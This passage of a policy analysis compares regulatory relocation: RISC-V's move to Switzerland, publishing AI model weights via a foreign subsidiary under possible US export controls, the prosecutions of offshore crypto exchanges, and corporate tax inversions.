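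Krste Asanović and two graduate students at Berkeley began work on RISC-V in 2010 and published the first manual a year later. According to RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V*, they filed no patents, and the design uses ideas that are at least 40 years old. Companies value it as a shared standard rather than as advanced technology. They design their own chips around it and can keep those designs secret. Nvidia alone shipped more than a billion RISC-V cores (processing units within chips) in 2024, according to Swissinfo.

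The RISC-V Foundation began in Delaware in 2015 and by late 2019 had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei. *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, explained that the foundation set the standard and controlled the trademark but did not own the technology. Calista Redmond, its chief executive, told Reuters that it had faced no restrictions so far, but that members around the world had said they would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were not incorporated in the United States. The board unanimously approved a move to Switzerland, where a new association, RISC-V International, took over in March 2020.

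Only the legal seat and the membership structure changed. The engineers stayed with their employers, many of them in the United States, and the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, continued to help run the organisation. The specification was not tied to a location, since anyone could already download it.

RISC-V International says the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions" and was not a response to any one country, company or event. The first claim is correct, but the second plays down the US trade dispute with China. The foundation first mentioned moving in December 2018, during that dispute, and Redmond spoke of "possible geopolitical disruption".

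### Whether the move changed its legal position

The move did not change the specification's status under the EAR. The specification already fell under the exclusion for published material, which depends on whether material is public, not on where its publisher is incorporated. The move did not loosen controls on unpublished technology either. A Qualcomm engineer in San Diego who wanted to send Huawei a confidential chip design faced the same licence rules before and after March 2020.

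The move changed the organisation's legal position. A Delaware corporation is a US person, so the president could have used IEEPA to forbid it to deal with its Chinese members. A Swiss association is harder to command, but the same order would still have bound the American members and the Linux Foundation. The association could have kept Huawei as a member and still lost many of the engineers working on the project.

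Members of Congress later proposed restricting engineers at American companies who work on RISC-V. *RISC-V chip technology emerges as new battleground*, another Reuters report, published in The Standard in October 2023, described this as the first major effort of its kind. Senator Mark Warner told Reuters that export-control laws were "not equipped to deal with the challenge of open-source software", whether in RISC-V or AI.

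That November, eighteen lawmakers from both parties asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to require a licence before any US person worked with China on RISC-V (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). Their letter described the Swiss headquarters as "potentially" an attempt to avoid US restrictions in advance, and added that American engineers reportedly did much of the work. The proposed rule would have applied to those engineers even though the association was based in Switzerland.

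The letter claimed that the Export Control Reform Act already gave the department this power. That is doubtful, because the act's provisions on US persons do not clearly cover ordinary commercial work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls regulating RISC-V "legally tenuous and potentially counterproductive".

The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers. It also said it would have to avoid harming American companies in international groups that work on the standard, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China's use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*.

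Warner tried again in September 2025 with a letter to Jeffrey Kessler at BIS (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). He complained that Chinese companies held nearly half the seats on the association's board. They included Huawei and Phytium, which are on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Warner acknowledged that BIS had historically treated most open-source technology as outside the EAR, but suggested using the deemed-export rules when American companies contribute to projects that such firms help govern.

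BIS is not known to have adopted either proposal. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 chip rule includes no restriction on work on the standard, and RISC-V International remains a Swiss association. The US government has therefore never tested the protection that the move was meant to provide. The move also had a political downside, since both letters cited it as a reason for suspicion.

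### Publishing a model through a Swiss subsidiary

As of December 2026, a company in California does not need a subsidiary in Zurich to publish a model's weights, because it can lawfully post them from California. A subsidiary would not have helped under the 2025 rule either, because that rule exempted published weights. Sending the file to Zurich first would only have added an export of unpublished weights.

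The subsidiary becomes useful only if the United States restricts publication itself. Suppose BIS requires a licence to export the weights of powerful models and stops excluding those weights from its controls when they are published. The table shows in which cases the company would then need a licence. In the second case, the subsidiary trains the model from scratch in Zurich.

| Step | Trained in California | Trained in Zurich |
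|---|---|---|
| Training | None to train, but perhaps one for foreign staff who handle the weights | None for the weights, but perhaps one for chips, code or know-how from the United States |
| Transfer to the subsidiary | Yes, because this is an export | No transfer takes place |
| Upload | Yes, because the weights are still of US origin | Only if BIS also claims foreign-trained weights, as it did in 2025, or controlled US content exceeds 25 per cent |
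| Hosting | Yes, wherever the server is | Yes for foreign downloads from a US server; on a foreign server, as for the upload |
| Continued support | Yes for new versions, and perhaps for unpublished technical help | Perhaps for help from California, but not for work that the Zurich staff do alone |

If the company trains the model in California, the government's best chance to intervene is when the company transfers the weights abroad. The weights are still private, the company is within reach of US courts, and BIS can refuse the licence. A company that transfers them without a licence commits the offence before the public sees the model. RISC-V's foundation did not face this problem because it had no private file to take to Switzerland.

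Training in Zurich avoids the transfer, but the choice of host could undo that benefit. Hugging Face, the most popular site for open weights, is an American company. If the subsidiary uploaded its model to a server in Virginia, that copy would be an item in the United States, and a download from Berlin would be an export. The subsidiary would need a host, and preferably backup hosts, with no servers in the United States. If an earlier step had violated the EAR, a host that knew of the violation could also be liable for storing or forwarding the file.

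AI developers can give up support more easily than encryption companies could. A bank that bought a security product in 1999 expected years of maintenance, whereas a developer can publish a model and never update it. The parent company would still have to keep its American engineers off the project if BIS revived a rule like section 744.9, the old control on technical assistance.

Congress could also make an American parent company responsible for anything its foreign subsidiary publishes. The US embargo on Cuba already binds foreign companies that Americans own or control. Only a developer that had moved abroad and had no American parent would escape such a rule.

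Even then, a ban could apply based on where the recipients are. New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute computer files for 3D-printing guns to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence. The law applies even if the server is overseas (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, now screens visitors to its website to exclude unlicensed people in New Jersey. A Zurich publisher with no American assets might ignore a similar federal law, but its executives would have to be careful where they travelled.

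### The free-speech argument

Developers would probably challenge a ban on publishing weights under the First Amendment. They would begin with *Bernstein* and the other encryption cases, which treated source code as a form of expression. They would add that requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, meaning that officials decide in advance what people may say, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the US government that it might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued in 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as the encryption controls did.

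The government would reply that people don't read weights, as Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but even an expert can learn almost nothing from billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer. He accepts that weights may also be scientific data, but doesn't think this changes their main use, which is to serve as instructions for a machine.

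Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make it speech. Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A rule that kept people from using a model at all might violate their rights, as a ban on a video game would. If someone released weights as a protest, the government would need an important reason unrelated to the message to stop them, and could restrict no more speech than necessary.

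A federal appeals court took a similar view of code in February 2026, when it rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is covered, courts must consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files expressed.

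Under that test, weights look more like object code than like Bernstein's program. A developer could strengthen its case by showing that researchers study the weights to learn how the model works, and by publishing them alongside a paper. A company that releases a commercial product with a short announcement would have a weaker case. The ruling is binding only in the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so a developer in California might get a better result there.

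The Supreme Court may settle the question. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or requires further signs of expression. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can prompt such a request, so it is weak evidence that the Court will take the case.

A developer could establish that the First Amendment covers model weights and still lose. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs, but it upheld a ban on posting the program because the law was aimed at what the program did. The government could make the same argument about a model that helps people make biological weapons. It would have more difficulty defending a ban on every model above a certain size, since many of those models would have shown no dangerous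 ability.

Publishing through a foreign subsidiary weakens the constitutional argument further. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if affiliated with American ones. The Zurich subsidiary could not rely on the amendment, so its parent or Americans who wanted the model would have to sue instead. The parent would have a simpler case if it tried to publish from California.

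### Why a release cannot be undone

Each person who downloads a model's weights gets a complete working copy. On a fast connection, a file the size of Covenant-72B takes less than an hour to download, so a court order the next morning would come too late. The host can delete its own copy but not those on other people's computers, and anyone who has one can post it again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, adds that users can remove the built-in safeguards through further training. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, because nobody has to install its new version.

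In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, but someone posted them on a file-sharing network about a week later. The model continued to circulate even after Meta asked websites to remove copies. The US State Department had a similar problem in 2013, when it used arms export rules to make Defense Distributed take down the files for its plastic pistol. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days.

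Punishment after a release therefore affects only the publisher and those who helped it. The government can fine the parent, prosecute its executives or sanction the subsidiary. It has considered such measures against foreign developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, officials suggested in 2026 that they would restrict Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction the laboratories behind them, SiliconANGLE reported. A sanctioned developer could lose its American customers and find its next model harder to train, but a user in Jakarta who already had the weights could keep using them.

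Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For the Swiss subsidiary, those are the supply of chips and the transfer from California, both of which come before the upload. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also prefers controls on chips and large-scale distillation to a ban on open weights, and he favors safety tests for powerful models, whether open or closed.

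Because a release is permanent, the government has a good reason to require a licence in advance, but courts distrust this kind of restriction most. In 1979 a federal judge accepted such a reason and stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. It would have the same difficulty blocking a model if people could already download a comparable one from a developer abroad.

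## Offshore cryptocurrency exchanges and US enforcement

Cryptocurrency exchanges are online markets where people trade bitcoin and similar assets. Unlike the maintainer of a chip standard, an exchange has to serve its customers every day. BitMEX, Binance, KuCoin and OKX operated through foreign parent companies and kept American customers without following the US rules for serving them. All four pleaded guilty in the United States, Binance in 2023 and the others in 2024 or 2025. Each had dealt with Americans for about six years or more before the government charged it.

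### The rules and the havens

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires businesses that transmit money to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, check who their customers are, and report suspicious transactions. An exchange that offers futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, must also register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Most states require their own licence, and US sanctions forbid Americans to trade with people in countries such as Iran.

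Identity checks were probably the most expensive of these duties, because they drive away both criminals and customers who simply want privacy. BitMEX advertised in 2015 that it did not need a customer's real name, and until August 2020 customers could open an account with just a verified email address. It also let them take positions worth up to 100 times their deposit.

The Seychelles suited cryptocurrency exchanges because registering a company there was cheap and exchanges needed no special licence until 2024. Malta began offering licences under a law written for the industry in 2018, and the Bahamas did the same in 2020. FTX, an exchange that later collapsed in a fraud, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021.

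Binance tried to base itself in several places. It left China in 2017, when the government banned cryptocurrency exchanges, and announced a move to Malta the next year. In 2020 Malta's regulator said that it had never authorised the company. By then Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, insisted that a decentralised company had no headquarters, according to Fortune (2023).

### BitMEX

Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed founded BitMEX in January 2014 and opened it for trading that November. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* (2020) charged the three founders and an early employee, Gregory Dwyer. It describes parent companies registered in the Seychelles that never had a physical presence there. From about 2017 to early 2019, BitMEX staff ran customer support, marketing and business development from an office in Manhattan.

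In September 2015 the CFTC stated in public orders that it considered cryptocurrencies commodities, which brought futures on them under its rules. BitMEX announced it was withdrawing from the United States and began to check customers' internet addresses. Prosecutors alleged that the founders meant the check to fail. BitMEX checked each customer only once, so anyone who had passed could later trade from the United States. It also let customers connect through Tor, a network that hides their location, and did nothing about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

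The indictment gives a good deal of evidence that the managers knew:

- Every monthly revenue report from November 2017 to July 2018 showed American customers trading.
- Delo let one American stay because he was "famous in Bitcoin", and changed the customer's recorded country.
- Reed denied under oath in January 2019 that he knew of reports identifying US customers, although he had received one the month before.
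- Hayes boasted that year that bribing officials in the Seychelles cost only "a coconut".

The defendants did not have to admit all of these allegations. But on 24 February 2022 Hayes and Delo pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Willkie's *Two BitMEX executives plead guilty to violating Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), and Reed and Dwyer did so later that year. None went to prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* lists their sentences: two years' probation for Hayes, including six months' home confinement; 30 months' probation for Delo; 18 months' probation for Reed; and one year's probation and a $150,000 fine for Dwyer.

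COIN360 reports that BitMEX agreed to pay $100 million to the CFTC and FinCEN in 2021, and that its founders agreed to pay the CFTC another $30 million in 2022. The company itself pleaded guilty in July 2024. In January 2025, more than ten years after it opened, a judge fined it a further $100 million.

### Binance

Binance grew faster, and its location was less clear. OFAC (2023), in its settlement with the company, calls it a Cayman Islands exchange with affiliates around the world. In a March 2023 complaint, the CFTC alleged that Binance used a "maze of corporate entities" to obscure who controlled the platform and where it was. The CFTC also alleged that even Binance's chief strategy officer had wrongly called the company Canadian. BNN Bloomberg, reporting on the complaint, adds that Binance had no board of directors.

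Binance's complex structure did not hide its dependence on American customers. The CFTC alleged that Zhao had privately put the US share of Binance's traffic at 20 to 30 per cent. Shearman & Sterling's *CFTC Charges Digital Asset Exchange And Its Founder* cites an internal document that attributed about 22 per cent of June 2019 revenue to American customers.

That month Binance said it would block Americans, and it later opened a separate American exchange, Binance.US. But its largest customers supplied much of the trading volume that attracted others to the main platform. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, Zhao and other executives planned to help these customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies. Employees phoned American customers and encouraged them to provide information suggesting they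 were outside the United States. Zhao replied "cool" when a colleague reported in a group chat that three large customers were happy to switch to non-US corporate accounts.

Binance pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023 to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, transmitting money without registering, and violating IEEPA, the statute behind most US sanctions. The sanctions offence arose because the exchange served both Americans and Iranians and its software matched buyers with sellers automatically, so some were bound to trade with each other. These trades totalled more than $898 million between January 2018 and May 2022.

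Binance agreed to forfeit about $2.51 billion and pay a fine of about $1.81 billion, a total of $4.32 billion. The Treasury's settlements were nominally about as large, with FinCEN alone assessing $3.4 billion, but the figures overlap. The Justice Department agreed to credit about $1.8 billion of its total towards the other agencies' penalties. Binance also accepted outside monitors and had to leave the United States completely.

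Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and resigned as chief executive. He admitted knowing that Binance had to register because it served Americans, and he had told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". In April 2024 a judge sentenced him to four months in prison and fined him $50 million.

### KuCoin and OKX

The two settlements of early 2025 involved much the same conduct. KuCoin's operator, Peken Global, was a Seychelles company. *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says that KuCoin served about 1.5 million registered users in the United States from September 2017 to March 2024. The exchange required no identifying information from customers until at least July 2023, and employees told people on social media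 that identity checks were optional, including people who had said they were American.

KuCoin pleaded guilty in January 2025, agreed to pay about $297 million and promised to stay out of the US market for at least two years. Its two indicted founders gave up any role in running it and forfeited about $2.7 million each. In return, prosecutors deferred the charges against them for two years.

OKX, also a Seychelles company, had officially banned Americans since 2017. *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that American customers made more than $1 trillion in transactions between 2018 and early 2024, most of them apparently by one trading firm. In April 2023 an employee advised a potential US customer to give the United Arab Emirates as their nationality and enter random digits for the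 identity number. OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025 to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay about $505 million. OKX's lawyer stressed that the settlement included no money laundering charge (Claims Journal, 2025).

OKX already had an American affiliate registered with FinCEN, so the group knew how to comply. Weeks after its guilty plea, it opened an exchange for American customers, with a regional headquarters in California.

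### How the United States reached them

The Bank Secrecy Act covers a money transmitter that does a substantial part of its business in the United States, wherever it is incorporated, so serving American customers was enough to bring a foreign exchange under it. FinCEN (2023) accordingly treated Binance as a "domestic financial institution" from July 2017 to July 2023. Claiming to have no headquarters does not exempt an exchange either, because the Act applies regardless of where a company is based.

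The US government also had leverage over offshore exchanges through dollar banking. A dollar payment between two foreign banks usually passes through a bank in the United States, so an exchange that loses access to US banks has trouble taking deposits from customers anywhere. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that a company Zhao controlled had moved billions of dollars of Binance customers' money through an American bank account.

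BitMEX, though, largely operated without dollars, taking deposits and charging fees only in bitcoin. Prosecutors relied instead on its customers, its Manhattan office and its marketing, which included parking three rented Lamborghinis outside a bitcoin conference in New York in May 2018. Servers mattered less, and neither the BitMEX indictment nor the Justice Department's announcements about the other three exchanges depend on a computer in the United States.

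The government could punish individuals only if they were in the country. Reed was the easiest to reach because he was in Massachusetts, where International Business Times reported his arrest while his three co-defendants were still at large. Delo surrendered in New York and Hayes in Hawaii, both in 2021. Zhao, a Canadian citizen, was living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and flew to Seattle to plead guilty. The Bahamas does have such a treaty. Police there arrested FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in December 2022, and he was in New York nine days later, though his offence was fraud rather than a missing licence.

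So most of these executives came to the United States voluntarily. A founder who stays in Dubai can avoid an American prison, but he risks arrest when he changes planes, and banks and regulators elsewhere are reluctant to deal with a company whose owner is a fugitive. Zhao's decision suggests that this pressure can be more effective than an extradition treaty, at least against someone who wants to keep his wealth and reputation.

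### Delay and penalties

The table shows the time from when each exchange started doing business with Americans to the first public charges. The penalties listed are those the government originally imposed on the companies.

| Exchange | Start | First charges | Delay | Fees from Americans | Company penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | November 2014 | October 2020 | 5 years 11 months | Unknown; over $1 billion worldwide | $200 million |
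| Binance | July 2017 | March 2023 | 5 years 8 months | $1.35 billion | $4.32 billion |
| KuCoin | September 2017 | March 2024 | 6 years 6 months | $184.5 million | $297 million |
| OKX | 2018 | February 2025 | 6 to 7 years | Hundreds of millions, including profits | $505 million |

The delay gave the companies time to grow very large. KuCoin had more than 30 million customers worldwide when it pleaded guilty. Binance became the world's largest exchange, partly because of its crimes, according to Merrick Garland, the attorney general at the time.

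Serving Americans illegally looks like a bad bargain for Binance if one counts only its American business, but a better one if one counts the whole company. The penalty was 3.2 times the fees Binance collected from American customers and 2.7 times the $1.6 billion in profit that the Justice Department attributed to them. The SEC alleged that the company took in at least $11.6 billion of revenue between June 2018 and July 2021, so the penalty was about 37 per cent of three years' revenue. Some of that revenue came from foreigners who used Binance because large American traders made it easy to buy and sell there.

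KuCoin forfeited an amount equal to its American fees and was also fined $112.9 million, so it paid 1.6 times those fees in total. OKX forfeited $420.3 million. The Justice Department did not say whether that amount matched OKX's American fees, but if it did, OKX paid 1.2 times those fees in total.

These ratios imply how likely enforcement had to be to deter an exchange. If costs and delay are ignored, an exchange that would pay 1.6 times its fees if caught still expects to profit when the chance of being caught is below about 62 per cent. The threshold is 83 per cent at OKX's ratio and 31 per cent at Binance's. Delay makes serving Americans illegally more attractive, since the company can spend the fees on growth for six years before it pays. Nobody knows the chance of enforcement, because the table omits exchanges that served Americans and were never charged.

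Of the offshore exchanges, BitMEX probably did best. *Bitcoin exchange owners charged by CFTC and US DoJ* (Duhaime, 2020) reports that the CFTC alleged BitMEX had received more than $11 billion in bitcoin and earned more than $1 billion in fees. The company and its founders owed $230 million, or less than 23 per cent of those fees. If Americans supplied more than 23 per cent of the business, the penalties were less than BitMEX had earned from them. Their exact share is not public, but the judge who imposed the 2025 fine noted that it was large, according to The Hill.

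### The pardons

On 27 March 2025 President Trump pardoned Hayes, Delo, Reed, Dwyer and the company that owned BitMEX. The pardon came hours before the deadline for the company's unpaid $100 million criminal fine, according to The Intercept's *Trump Just Pardoned … a Corporation?* (2025). Margaret Love, the government's pardon attorney in the 1990s, knew of no earlier full pardon for a corporation. BitMEX and its founders were left with $130 million in civil penalties, less than 13 per cent of the fees the CFTC had alleged.

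Trump pardoned Zhao that October, after Zhao had served his sentence. The pardon did not cover Binance, which kept its conviction and its monitors. It also could not return money already in the Treasury, because under an 1877 Supreme Court decision only Congress can authorise such a refund. A company that pays promptly can therefore end up worse off than one that, like BitMEX, waits for a pardon.

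Semafor's *Trump pardons billionaire Binance founder* (2025) says that the pardon followed extensive lobbying by Zhao and Binance, and that Binance had added billions of dollars to the value of the Trump family's cryptocurrency interests. House Judiciary Democrats (2026), a partisan source, calculate that Trump's pardons have cancelled nearly $1.7 billion in restitution, fines and forfeitures in all types of cases. BitMEX's fine would be about 6 per cent of that total.

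The pardons weaken deterrence more for companies that expect a friendly president. But an exchange that started serving Americans in 2014 could not have known who would be president in 2025. At most, it could have counted on a long delay, with several elections that might bring in a more sympathetic government.

### Changes in enforcement policy

The Justice Department also changed which cases it would bring. In April 2025 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche disbanded the department's cryptocurrency enforcement team and told prosecutors to stop charging exchanges for unwittingly breaking regulations. They could still charge a company that knew it had to register and wilfully failed to. The SEC dropped its suit against Binance the following month. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen had counted 14 cases against cryptocurrency companies that the administration had halted or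 dropped by the beginning of April.

Under Blanche's test, prosecutors could probably still have charged all four exchanges, given what their managers wrote and said, but the test would protect a more careful company that served Americans without leaving evidence that it knew the rules applied. Some prosecutions have continued. Mayer Brown's *Virtual Currency Exchange Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* (2025) describes a peer-to-peer exchange that admitted in December 2025 to conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act and two other laws.

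Binance is under investigation again. In September 2026 the Justice Department said that companies had used the exchange to send $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). Binance was still under a court-ordered monitor at the time (Daodu, 2026, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*). Prosecutors in Manhattan have applied to seize $61 million that they link to sales of Iranian oil, and the department is reviewing whether Binance has kept to its 2023 settlement. Prosecutors had not charged Binance or its employees by October, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by FintecDaily (2026, *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议*).

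The Binance investigation shows why a guilty plea is worth more to the government than the fine that comes with it. Because Binance wants to keep operating, the government can monitor it for years and reopen the case if the company breaks its promises, even though its founder has been pardoned.

### Exchanges compared with AI developers

Under a law like the MONITOR Act, a developer that moved to London and sold Americans access to a closed-weight model would be in much the same position as Binance. Officially banning Americans would not protect the developer if it made the ban easy to get round with a VPN. The exchanges could have escaped the US rules by actually giving up American customers, and the developer could do the same, but each would lose one of its largest markets.

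Publishing weights differs from running an exchange because the developer does not need its customers afterwards. The United States could take six years to reach a settlement with Binance and still change how the exchange worked, because every later trade went through a platform that Binance controlled. Six years after a developer released its weights, the government could punish the people responsible but could not recall the copies. A forfeiture based on fees from American customers, like KuCoin's, might also collect nothing if the developer had given the model away.

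The government would therefore have to act much faster against a publisher than it did against the exchanges. It acted that fast when it issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic, and it did not have to prove that anyone had knowingly broken the law. But the order depended on the models being subject to US export rules, whereas the Bank Secrecy Act applied to the exchanges because they had US customers.

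## Corporate tax inversions and the rules against them

A Seychelles parent company did not protect BitMEX or KuCoin, because the Bank Secrecy Act applies to any exchange with enough American customers. For corporate tax, by contrast, the place of incorporation decides whether a company is American, so for years a company could cut its US tax by putting a new foreign parent above itself, a move called an inversion. Management, staff and customers mostly stayed where they were. From 2004 Congress and the Treasury made inversions steadily harder, and their rules are a possible model for a law that would disregard an AI developer's new address.

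### How an inversion works

Suppose an American company with subsidiaries in Germany and Japan wants an Irish parent. In the simplest form, the steps are:

- Before: shareholders own the American company, which owns the American business and the two foreign subsidiaries.
- During: the American company sets up a new company in Ireland. Shareholders hand over their American shares and receive Irish ones in return.
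- After: shareholders own the Irish company, which owns the American company. The group sets up any new foreign business under the Irish parent.

An inversion changes a company's tax bill, but its chief executive can still work in Ohio, and its factories and customers stay the same. Until 2018 the United States taxed its companies on their worldwide profits at 35 per cent, less a credit for foreign taxes, although they could defer the tax on most foreign profits until they brought the money home. A foreign parent owed US tax only on what it earned in the United States.

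The parent could reduce even the tax on its American subsidiary's profit by lending the subsidiary money, because the subsidiary deducted the interest from its taxable profit. Moving $100 million of profit this way from the United States to Ireland, where the rate was 12.5 per cent, saved $22.5 million.

When a company inverted, its shareholders usually owed capital gains tax on the exchange of their shares, and the company risked bad publicity and the loss of government contracts.

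### From McDermott to the 2004 act

The first known inversion was in 1983, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017). McDermott, an engineering and construction company, moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. No other company inverted until 1994. A wave of inversions between 1999 and 2002 included those of Ingersoll-Rand and Nabors Industries. Many of the new parent companies were in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which had no corporate income tax.

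*Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021) reports that inverted companies typically kept their headquarters in the United States and did not systematically move investment or jobs abroad. In 2002 Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from giving contracts to inverted companies. In October 2004 it added section 7874 to the tax code and applied it to deals completed after 4 March 2003, so companies could not avoid the law by rushing through an inversion while Congress debated it. Inversions had already slowed in 2003, when companies began to expect a retroactive law.

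### The tests in section 7874

Section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, applies when a foreign company acquires substantially all of an American company's property. A group is exempt if it has "substantial business activities" in the new parent's country. Otherwise, its tax treatment depends on how much of the foreign company the former American shareholders own after the acquisition. Under Treasury rules made final in 2015, a group passes the activity test only if that country has at least 25 per cent each of its employees, assets and income. The employee requirement applies to both headcount and pay, so a company can't meet it by hiring many low-paid workers.

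In each of the three deals below, an American company merges with a smaller Irish one under an Irish parent. The combined group is worth $10 billion and does too little business in Ireland to pass the activity test.

If the American company is worth $8.5 billion, its former shareholders own 85 per cent of the Irish parent. When they own 80 per cent or more, the United States taxes the Irish parent as an American company. Section 7874 overrides tax treaties, so the company can't use one to avoid this.

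If the American company is worth $7 billion, its shareholders keep 70 per cent of the parent. Between 60 and 80 per cent, the parent counts as foreign, but the American company loses some of the tax benefit for ten years. If it transfers patents to the parent at a gain of $500 million and has $500 million of losses from earlier years, those losses could normally cancel most or all of the gain. Under section 7874, its taxable income cannot be lower than the gain, so it owes $105 million at today's 21 per cent rate.

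If the American company is worth $5.5 billion, its shareholders keep 55 per cent, and section 7874 does not apply. The Congressional Budget Office would still call the deal an inversion, because the original shareholders keep control.

A company cannot reduce its former shareholders' stake in the new foreign parent from 85 per cent to 55 by selling new shares to the public as part of the deal, because the ownership test does not count those shares. Officials can also disregard transfers made mainly to avoid the inversion rules.

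### Mergers, the Treasury and Pfizer

The 2004 act ended the simple share exchange with a new subsidiary in a tax haven. Companies could still invert by passing the activity test, for which the Treasury at one point accepted 10 per cent. The insurance broker Aon and the drilling companies Ensco and Rowan moved to Britain on this basis. The Treasury raised the threshold to 25 per cent in 2012. Marples and Gravelle say this effectively closed the route, but Cardtronics, which runs cash machines, announced in 2016 that it would use the test to move to Britain.

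Other companies merged with smaller foreign ones. In 2012 the American manufacturer Eaton agreed to buy Cooper Industries, an Irish company that had itself inverted from the United States before the 2004 act. Eaton's shareholders were to own 73 per cent of the combined company. Eaton expected the merger to save $535 million in 2016, including $165 million in tax, so tax was probably not the only reason for the deal.

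By September 2014, ten companies with about $300 billion in assets had announced inversions that year. The Treasury then issued a notice that made it harder for inverted companies to use their untaxed foreign profits and for merging companies to get under the ownership thresholds. For example, an American company could no longer shrink itself with a very large dividend just before the merger. A second notice, in November 2015, restricted mergers that put the new parent in a third country.

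That month Pfizer agreed to merge with Allergan, an Irish drug company, in a deal worth $160 billion. Pfizer's shareholders would have kept 56 per cent, below the 60 per cent threshold. Allergan was large enough for this partly because it had grown by merging with American companies. On 4 April 2016 the Treasury announced that it would disregard shares the foreign company had issued for such acquisitions over the previous three years.

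If $2 billion of the Irish company's $4.5 billion in the 55 per cent deal above came from recent American acquisitions, that part no longer counts. The American shareholders then hold $5.5 billion of $8 billion, or 69 per cent, and section 7874 applies. The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness estimated that the new rule raised the share attributed to Pfizer's shareholders to about 70 per cent.

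Pfizer and Allergan called off the merger two days later and blamed the new rule, according to *Anti-Inversion Rules, the Pfizer-Allergan Merger, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Challenge* (2017). The Treasury had removed enough of the tax benefit to make the deal unattractive, but it had not banned the merger, and at 70 per cent the Irish parent would still have counted as foreign.

The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the rule in court. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas held that the government should have asked for public comment before putting it into force. The IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2018) later finalized the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is less likely to lose in court for skipping public comment, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the requirement to seek it.

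In December 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and changed how it taxed foreign profits. It also taxed the profits that companies had already built up abroad, at 15.5 per cent for cash and 8 per cent for other assets. A company has to pay 35 per cent on those profits instead if it inverts within ten years of the law, before late December 2027, and its former shareholders keep between 60 and 80 per cent of the new foreign parent. For a company with $10 billion in foreign cash, the bill rises from $1.55 billion to $3.5 billion.

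### Whether the rules reduced inversions

The Congressional Budget Office counted 60 completed inversions from 1983 to 2015, or 73 including those that followed a bankruptcy or a private equity takeover. It could compare worldwide tax before and after inversion for 26 of the companies. On average, their tax fell from 29 to 18 per cent of earnings, which saved each about $45 million in the first year, though seven had higher tax expenses than expected. The figures exclude companies that made losses.

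Companies that inverted before the 2004 act cut their tax rates by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 6 for those that inverted afterwards. The act seems to have made inversions less profitable as well as harder, though the later companies may already have lowered their taxes in other ways.

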